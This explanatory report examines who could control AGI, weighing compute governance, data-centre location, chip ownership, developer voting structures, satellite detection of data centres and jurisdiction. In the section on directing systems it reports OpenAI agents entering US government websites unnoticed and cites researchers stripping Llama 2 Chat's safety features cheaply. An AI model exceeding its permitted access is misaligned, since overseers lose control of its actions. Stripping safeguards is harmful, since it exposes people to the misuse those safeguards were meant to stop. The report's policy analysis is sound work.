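# Who would control AGI, and whether governments or the location of data centres limit which firm can run frontier AI

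## What it means to control AGI, and the argument from location

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers disagree about what exactly counts as AGI and whether any existing system qualifies. If a firm builds an AGI, somebody will decide whether it runs, who runs it and what it works on. Part of the dispute over who would make those decisions is about where data centres are. The most capable AI models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and every data centre is on some state's territory. Some people argue that governments could therefore decide which firm runs advanced AI. Others reply that firms this rich, and their owners, can influence the governments that would have to act.

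### Where the line for AGI runs

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that description, arguing that human thinking isn't really general and that the wording leaves out physical tasks such as moving around. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this by scoring models on ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories. The score deliberately leaves out motor skills and the specialist know-how that people get paid for, so a high score would not directly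 predict how much work a model could take over.

Whether a given model counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2025 fail a test like Hendrycks's because it requires adult-level performance across the whole range of abilities, and theirs was uneven. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

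In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and has named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the missing pieces (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). The best models of November 2026 still scored only about half on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). That fits Ethan Mollick's description of one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as "jagged AGI" (reported by thezvi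 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

For the question of control, whether a model counts as AGI matters less than how much hardware it needs once it does. Definitions of AGI differ on this point. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would not use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. If AGI turned out like that, the argument from location would no longer hold. But the systems that firms are building are large and need a lot of computing power.

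### Why software needs so much hardware

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the machines and software that run it. A developer trains the model on chips, which run a very large amount of data through a neural network and adjust the network's weights, which are numbers, until it predicts well. Running the finished model is called inference, in which chips use the weights to compute an answer to each request. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run a copy of the model. Once a developer publishes the file for anyone to download (open weights), nobody can reliably withdraw it from circulation.

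An AGI would be software, so its file could be sent over the internet. Its work would be harder to move, because running a model, known as inference, requires new calculations on physical chips for every output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy of a trained model might need only a few dozen chips, while a model in high demand needs thousands of them in specialised data centres. It also cites an older estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. Ambitious tasks need even more computing power. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days to build it.

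Control over compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI, is therefore mostly control over the scale at which AI can be used. It tightly constrains a firm that wants an AGI to do the work of a large workforce, but it constrains somebody with a stolen model file and a few racks of chips much less.

### Stopping, choosing and directing

People use "control" to mean at least three powers, and it's easy to prove that a government has one of them and then talk as if it had the others.

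The power to stop is the ability to halt a system. The data centre's operator has this power directly, since whoever holds a chip can cut its network connection or electricity. A government that can give orders to the operator has the same power indirectly.

The power to choose is the ability to decide which firm may run a frontier system. To have it, the government must keep every unapproved firm off the necessary machines continuously, not just once, and at least one approved firm must be able and willing to run such a system.

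The power to direct a system is the ability to decide what it is for, and the developer usually has it. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets out which safeguards the company put on Fable and which organisations may apply for Mythos without them. A developer can lose this power when a model's weights are public. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and one chip to remove the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model. The developer's power can also be incomplete when it keeps the weights to itself. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed its own agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the company did not notice at the time.

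A government can have the power to stop a firm from offering a model without the power to direct how the model is used. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives. Such an order cuts off a model's users, but it doesn't give officials the weights, or the engineers they would need to use the model for their own purposes.

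### The argument from location

In premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Frontier systems need a great deal of specialised compute.
2. That compute sits in large, fixed, visible buildings.
3. Each of those buildings stands in some state's territory.
4. Within its territory a state commands the law and, in the end, force.
5. So states can decide which firm runs frontier systems.

The conclusion is about the power to choose which firm runs frontier AI. Premises 1 to 4 provide most of the support for it, but they establish only that each state can stop what runs on its own soil. The argument also assumes that officials can find out whose model is running in a given building, and that a firm turned away by one state cannot set up just as well in another. Neither assumption is absurd, but neither follows from the data centre's location.

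Sastry and colleagues were the first to set out in full the case for governing AI through compute, though they credit T. Hwang with drawing attention to the idea in 2018. They emphasise hardware more than territory. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and the group claims that they have four properties.

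Large-scale compute is detectable. In early 2024, an AI supercomputer had tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts, and sat in a building that needed permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that even when a data centre is in plain view, an observer cannot tell which models it hosts. A government would need reports from the owner to learn that.

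Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever possesses the chips can keep others from using them, and capacity in use by one user is unavailable to anyone else. The argument from location depends most on this property, because it lets whoever commands an operator also command the operator's customers. In 2024 those customers included most AI developers, which rented their chips.

Compute is easier to *quantify* than talent. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second, so regulators can set a legal threshold and check compliance.

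Finally, compute comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Premises 1 to 5 are not about this concentration. It gives states with authority over the suppliers leverage over chips before they reach any building, even if the firm in question has no data centre in those states.

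The group argues that these properties would let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom", and enforce rules. The second of these is close to the power to choose. None of the three would let governments direct a system's daily work, although some of the group's more speculative proposals, such as digital votes and vetoes over risky training runs, come closer to this.

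The same paper concedes that controlling compute has many drawbacks. Monitoring compute can invade privacy and leak trade secrets, controls can slow an industry that has thrived on open access, and central authority over such an important resource invites abuse. The method may also stop working. Specialised models can be dangerous with little compute; AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4. Firms cut off from chips may smuggle them, use weaker ones or rent them abroad, and a country under export controls may build its own supply chain. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, and developers may learn to split one training run across many smaller sites.

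The group answers the worry about algorithms by arguing that a given ability takes less compute over time, but the best systems of the day keep needing more as long as extra scale brings gains, so the leaders remain few and governable. That seems right for frontier systems. It works less well for AGI, because the frontier moves with the leaders, while AGI, on most definitions, is a fixed level of ability. The first firm to reach AGI may well need an enormous data centre, so premise 1 would hold for it, but premise 1 could be a good deal weaker for the tenth firm some years later.

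Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which gave them an interest in how governments regulate compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues disclose this in their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and call suspicion about it healthy. The paper's physical claims are fairly easy to check independently, so its judgments about which firms a set of rules would burden deserve more of that suspicion.

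### The reply from influence

Sastry and colleagues write that society could monitor and restrict compute "should it choose to do so". The counterargument starts from that condition. With the numbering carried on:

6. A state acts only through officials: presidents, ministers, regulators, legislators, judges.
7. Outsiders can influence officials, with money, future jobs, expert advice or plain access.
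8. The firms that run frontier systems, and their owners, have the means to do this and a great deal to gain from it.
9. So a state's power over data centres may go unused, or officials may use it on behalf of a favoured firm.

Advocates of compute governance grant much of this. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful actors, including corporations, "may try to wield the power of the state for their ...". Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, repeated the warning for policymakers and added that officials might find new opportunities for corruption. They want safeguards such as judicial review, inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports, though officials would run most of these too. But a firm that has won over one regulator has not necessarily won over the courts, so premise 7 is stronger for a single office than for a whole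 state.

The two outcomes in 9 affect the argument from location differently. If the state doesn't use its power, whichever firms can afford the chips run the systems, and the state's authority exists only on paper. A possible example is the "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It left audits to the companies' own boards and, Görgen writes, provided for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The government declined to use a power, but that alone isn't evidence that anyone bought its restraint. Officials also hold back for other reasons, which could include a sincere belief in a race with China. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes company leaders who say only government can slow them down and a government that leaves the pace to the market, with both pointing to that race.

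Officials could use their power to choose to favour one firm. Some researchers have proposed that firms should need a licence to use very large amounts of compute. Critics objected that such licences could keep out competitors and invite regulatory capture, where an industry comes to steer its own regulator. If that happened, the officials' power would fully apply to the excluded firms, so Premise 5 would be true, but a private firm would still have made the choice.

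The two arguments therefore conflict only over the word "can" in premise 5. Somebody who presses the reply from influence can accept premises 1 to 4, and has some reason to, because a firm gains little by courting officials who could neither hurt it nor help it. If "can" means that states have the means to decide, the conclusion survives 6 to 9. If it means that public officials would in fact decide, and on the public's behalf, the conclusion needs a further premise about how those officials behave, which facts about buildings and chips don't supply. A defender of the argument from location need not dispute 6 and 7, since they are true of every power a state has, including the power to tax these same firms. The defender can only reply that influence has limits, which would have to be shown with evidence about particular decisions.

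Cheaper models, scattered training and firms that move pose a different sort of challenge to premises 1 to 3, one that would remain even if the government had perfect integrity. Premise 4 looks the safest today, but Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, doubts that it will stay so. She expects every country's military to depend wholly on AI eventually, and thinks the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. The force in premise 4 would then depend on systems that might have been built by the firm the state wanted to restrain.

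## Finding who runs a frontier system and who owns the machines

Before a government can halt a frontier system, or choose who runs one, it needs to know which companies to give orders to, and there are usually several. Somebody elects the developer's board. The developer often rents its chips from another company, which may keep them in a building run by a third. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nscale owns the chips at Start Campus's site in Sines, Portugal, and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI also notes that Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it gets from smaller cloud companies, so a model running in Sines could belong to a fourth firm.

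### What each company can switch off

The company that runs a data centre can turn off everything inside, but it may have no way of telling one customer's model from another's. The owner of the chips can lock out a single customer, decline to renew its contract, or give the same machines to somebody else.

The developer can withdraw one model and leave the others running, or refuse a particular user. The people who can replace the developer's directors can change who makes its decisions, but they have no direct access to the machines and would probably need days or months to get their way.

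An order to the developer is an official's most precise option, but it also depends most on the developer's cooperation. An order to the chip owner can work even if the developer objects, provided they are different companies. Google owns most of the machines its AI lab uses, so nobody outside Google could switch off most of that lab's work, except perhaps a landlord or an electricity supplier.

Cloud companies sometimes run models that other firms developed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to such models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting the machines behind these services would add roughly 25% to OpenAI's compute and to Anthropic's. OpenAI gets some of the revenue from these services but has no operational control over them. To stop those copies of its models, it would have to rely on its contract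 with the cloud company.

### Who can give the developer orders

At SpaceX and Meta, one person can decide what the company does. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which develops the Grok models. Elon Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes shortly before the company listed on the stock market, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for that listing, one class of his shares lets him elect a majority of the board, and his combined votes let him elect the rest. Only holders of that class of shares can remove him as chief executive, so in practice no one can remove him without his consent. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held about 60% of the votes in 2025.

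At Google's parent company, Alphabet, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of the votes in 2025, though neither had a majority alone.

OpenAI has no controlling shareholder of this kind. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company that runs the business and can remove them. Microsoft held about 27% of that company at the time and had no comparable right. But such rules do not always determine who runs the company in practice. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

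Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. Its shares began trading in November 2026, and its prospectus divides authority between its founders and a trust. The seven co-founders have their own company, Founder LLC, which holds a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares other people buy (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). A majority of the founders decides how Founder LLC votes (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*), so while all seven remain, any four can decide.

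The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors who were willing to dismiss him.

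The trust may not have final control either. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule it if they act with the employees, who hold a special class of share for certain votes. On the same reading, the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on that committee.

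At four of the five developers, a handful of people can outvote all the other shareholders on most questions. A government that wants one of these developers to cooperate voluntarily needs to persuade very few people. Those people can also take political positions that other shareholders dislike with little risk of losing their jobs. But their voting rights don't exempt a company from lawful orders or give them control over machines that someone else owns. Google and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic, but thezvi notes that their shares carry no votes. Their power over Anthropic comes mainly from the machines they own and rent out.

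### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because real performance varies with the task.

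Most of this capacity belongs to the hyperscalers, companies with very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data miss some chips, but the trend helps anyone who wants to govern AI through its hardware, because orders to five companies, all with headquarters in the United States, would cover most of the machines.

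Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, 29%, or nearly 6 million, belong to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and many others outside the five hyperscalers. That is more than three times what OpenAI was using. A developer that all five hyperscalers turned away could look to these other owners, but would have trouble assembling enough chips for a frontier system.

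Ownership is a poor guide to which developer uses a machine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Estimated use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owned most of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
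| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use. The estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity is among the better ones, because the company has disclosed its total data-centre power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Analysts can convert that figure into an estimated number of chips, and the result roughly agrees with press reports of what OpenAI spent on cloud services. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's earlier work relied partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI guessed at Anthropic's capacity.

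The estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta are the least certain, with upper bounds more than two and a half times the lower ones. Epoch AI has a reasonable idea of how many chips the parent companies own, but knows much less about how they divide them between the AI lab, the systems that rank posts and advertisements, and, in Google's case, cloud customers. SpaceXAI has by far the narrowest interval because at the end of 2025 it mostly used two big sites that it owned, so its computing power could be estimated by measuring those sites. That has since become harder, because SpaceX now rents much of this capacity to other firms.

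The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million were installed and working at the time, so the five developers would have had about 38% of the total. If installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes, the working total could have been 12 million and their share about half. The other chips run less prominent language models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for fields such as biology and robotics.

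A government that wants to choose who runs frontier AI could miss half or more of the world's AI compute if it watched only the five leading developers, and a newcomer would not need much of that compute to start. According to Epoch AI, a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time, though GPT-4 is no longer a frontier model.

The spare capacity may not last. In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. This growth would require enormous spending. If it happened, a government would have far fewer users to keep track of.

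The word "owner" is also loose in these data, because Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally. Outside investors own part of some of SpaceXAI's data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a very large site that Meta is building in Louisiana. Other companies have pledged their data centres as security for loans. If one of them defaulted, a lender could gain some control over the machines.

### Detecting data centres from satellite images

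Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres is a good test of Sastry and colleagues' claim that large-scale compute is detectable. Epoch AI has no legal power to enter a building or demand a document, so if it can find the sites, a government should be able to as well.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find AI data centres, often starting from a news report. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, the analysts searched satellite images of Madison County until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it looked like an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Three features help to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

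The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the building has to get rid of it. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans and measure how wide the fans are. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, converts those measurements into cooling capacity. The power available to the computing equipment, known as IT power, then follows:

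IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow stated in a permit for the building converts to about 212 megawatts.

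Backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so a company normally needs an air-quality permit for them. The application lists the number of generators and the power of each, and some applications include blueprints and the name of the facility's owner. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so generator capacity can help estimate the site's total power. Full backup is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres, where generator capacity can be far below the total.

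Analysts estimate the number of chips at a site from its IT power. They multiply the rated power of one chip by a factor that accounts for everything else in the server and the computing halls, then divide the IT power by the result. The factor is 1.74 for many servers, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts. The compute estimates are less certain than the power estimates because often nobody outside the company knows which chips are inside, and Epoch AI has to infer the type from what the owner was buying at about that time.

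Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for the three largest sites it tracked in November 2026:

| Site | IT power | Owner of the chips | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis area | 946 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

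For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The table shows how much power the computing equipment could draw, which may be more than it draws on a given day.

Epoch AI reports that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle and about 590 to 1,150 for Abilene. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the three sites could easily be wrong. The ranking by compute may also differ from the ranking by power, because some chips do more calculations per watt than others. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would pass a million H100-equivalents in July, when New Carlisle would have around 820,000.

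The method can also fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because the building was far too small to use that much. Where other evidence exists, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same cases, so estimates for a new site could easily be less accurate. Several independent sources help more than a better model would. The group has six estimates for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts for the whole facility, and it settled on 147.

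An error of 40% hardly matters to a government official who wants to know whether a building could train a frontier model. The official needs only the right order of magnitude, which satellite images and permits can provide. Missing sites are a bigger problem. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute (range 30% to 79%). Part of the gap is deliberate, because the group concentrates on large, recent sites and on the United States. Smaller data centres are harder to find, and together they have a lot of capacity. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

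A government could get much of this missing information within its own territory by asking grid companies who buys the electricity and requiring chip sellers to report deliveries. Abroad, it would be in a position closer to Epoch AI's, and many countries put fewer permits online.

Satellite images don't show whose model a data centre is running. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site, even when its analysis of the building is perfect, because developers and cloud companies often keep their arrangements secret. For CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, and Oracle's in Batam, Indonesia, its data list an owner but no user. The claim that compute is detectable therefore holds for the biggest sites, but officials need contracts, company records or a cooperative operator to identify the user. Much of what the public knows about whose data centres Anthropic uses comes from the prospectus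 it had to file before selling shares.

### Who could cut Anthropic off

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, including Nvidia GPUs it rents from SpaceXAI. Each of these three suppliers could physically disconnect Anthropic at very short notice, but their contracts and their own interests make this unlikely.

SpaceXAI is the owner that could most easily take its machines back. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and later added part of Colossus 2. Musk said that month that SpaceX had asked for the short term, that it would give Anthropic a reasonable "off-ramp", and that it "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce (NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026)). Three months earlier he had called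 Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". His opinion had improved by the time of the deal, but his share of the votes would let him reverse the company's position without anyone else's agreement.

The two companies have since amended the agreements. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), neither side can cancel before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. After that, either can leave with 90 days' written notice. SpaceX could therefore take the capacity back without breaking the contract from about the end of April 2027 under the first agreement and the end of June under the second. In November an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Nobody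 has reported a notice of cancellation.

It's hard to say exactly how much compute Anthropic would lose, because its share of Colossus 2 is not public. Colossus 1 alone has somewhat under 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic's payments suggest that the whole arrangement is much bigger than Colossus 1. They should reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute from all its suppliers. The payments probably overstate how much compute Anthropic would lose, because Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic pays SpaceX well above the usual price.

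SpaceX would lose a lot too. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic.

Amazon matters more to Anthropic and is committed for longer. At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle site held about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's total. Epoch AI projects that in autumn 2026, New Carlisle and two Amazon sites in Mississippi that Anthropic uses will together hold about 1.5 million, more than Anthropic had worldwide a year earlier. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

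Press reports call these deals largely non-cancellable, but the terms they describe mostly protect the suppliers. If Anthropic spends less than it promised, it has to pay Google the difference, and its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. The Microsoft contract is non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. These terms don't establish when a supplier may suspend the service. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer who breaks their rules or creates a security risk, though a customer of Anthropic's size would have negotiated its own.

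A cloud provider can suspend a customer quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before removing it from Amazon's servers, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler was a small customer, whereas suspending Anthropic would put $110 billion of Amazon's promised revenue at risk and damage a company in which Amazon has invested billions.

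Anthropic would also lose customers if it broke with Amazon or Google. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through the two companies' cloud marketplaces, where they collected the payments on its behalf. Both companies also develop competing models and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its partners' interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that suppliers could reduce, reprice or end its access to compute. A supplier that wanted to favour its own models could also deliver new capacity slowly or charge more for it, without cutting Anthropic off.

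Anthropic would still have its models if any one of its suppliers left. It could load the weights onto another supplier's machines, and its experience with three kinds of chip would make the move easier than for a firm that used only one. Finding free machines would be difficult. Anthropic itself expects demand for advanced AI to exceed supply, with compute as the main limit. In the months after losing a large site, it would have to ration its remaining compute between training new models and serving customers.

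For the same reason, a government that gave orders to only one of these suppliers would reduce Anthropic's computing power without stopping the company. To stop it through its suppliers, officials would have to order Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller cloud companies to cut it off at about the same time. It would be simpler to order Anthropic itself to stop, and turn to the suppliers if it refused. Google and Meta own most of their machines, so if either refused an order, officials would have few options short of going to the site or the electricity company.

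Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres, for which partners provide the land, power and buildings. It has about $161.2 billion of lease obligations for equipment related to Broadcom, a chip company, and neither side can cancel those leases unless the other defaults. This gives Anthropic more secure access to the chips than a rental with 90 days' notice would. However, its partners would still run the buildings and could turn off the power.

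## Working out which governments have authority over a data centre and its users

An order to switch off a frontier system binds a company only if it comes from a government with authority over that company, and often more than one government has that authority. Nscale, which has its headquarters in London, owns the chips at the data centre in Sines, Portugal. Microsoft, which uses the chips, and Nvidia, which designed them, are American. Portugal, Britain and the United States therefore each have legal grounds to interfere with what runs there.

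### Territory, nationality and supply

Two of these reasons are old principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its territory, and what people do elsewhere if it has substantial effects there. The state where a data centre stands is its host state. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company's home state is where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes data-centre operators as "jurisdictional hooks", because an operator's home state can use its authority over the company to affect what happens in a data centre abroad.

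The third reason is control over the supply of chips. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to foreign places or persons. The United States applies its controls to advanced AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, on the ground that American technology went into them. It also claims authority over their resale and some of their uses. Other governments may object, but the controls don't depend on their agreement, because the United States can punish Nvidia and its main American rivals at home.

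The "effects" part of the territorial principle matters most to states with many AI users and few chips. The European Union can set conditions for selling an AI service to Europeans, no matter where the model runs. If a developer ignores those conditions, the EU can fine the developer and bar it from the European market, but the EU can't shut down a data centre in Texas.

### Why a legal claim falls short of control

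Lawyers distinguish a state's right to make rules from its right to enforce them. A state can make rules that apply far beyond its borders, but it can mostly enforce them only on its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. American marshals therefore can't lawfully enter a Microsoft data centre in Portugal and shut it down, but American officials can threaten Microsoft with penalties in the United States if it doesn't do so itself.

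A home state can therefore enforce an order only through the company, while a host state can send police to the data centre. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) draws on this difference when it describes territorial jurisdiction as the most enforceable kind, and one that every state has, however small. The difference is smaller for cloud computing than for a factory, because a cloud company starts, stops and allots its machines with software called a control plane, which staff can often operate from another country. An order from the home state could take effect within minutes without anybody entering the building.

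The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand data from an American company regardless of where the company stores it. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), Congress passed it after investigators had trouble getting data that American cloud companies held abroad. The act covers only handing over records, although people often cite it as proof that American law reaches data centres everywhere. An official who wanted Amazon to stop a customer's machines in Frankfurt would need a different law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader on paper, since it obliges Chinese citizens and companies to help with intelligence work when told to.

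If the home state and the host state give opposite orders, the company has to break one state's law. Its choice will depend largely on what each state can do to it. A host state can seize one building and arrest the local staff, while the home state can usually reach the headquarters, the executives and most of the money. That favours the home state, but a host state can sometimes get the company's decision reversed, as India did in July 2025. After the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake, the American company Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

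### How unevenly the world's compute is spread

Authority over local data centres is of little use to a state without any. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where customers can rent AI chips. In October 2023 they used the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to record which Nvidia chips each company offered in each of its cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres near one city. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered these chips. Of those 101 regions, 27 were in China, 22 in the United States and 52 in the rest of the world.

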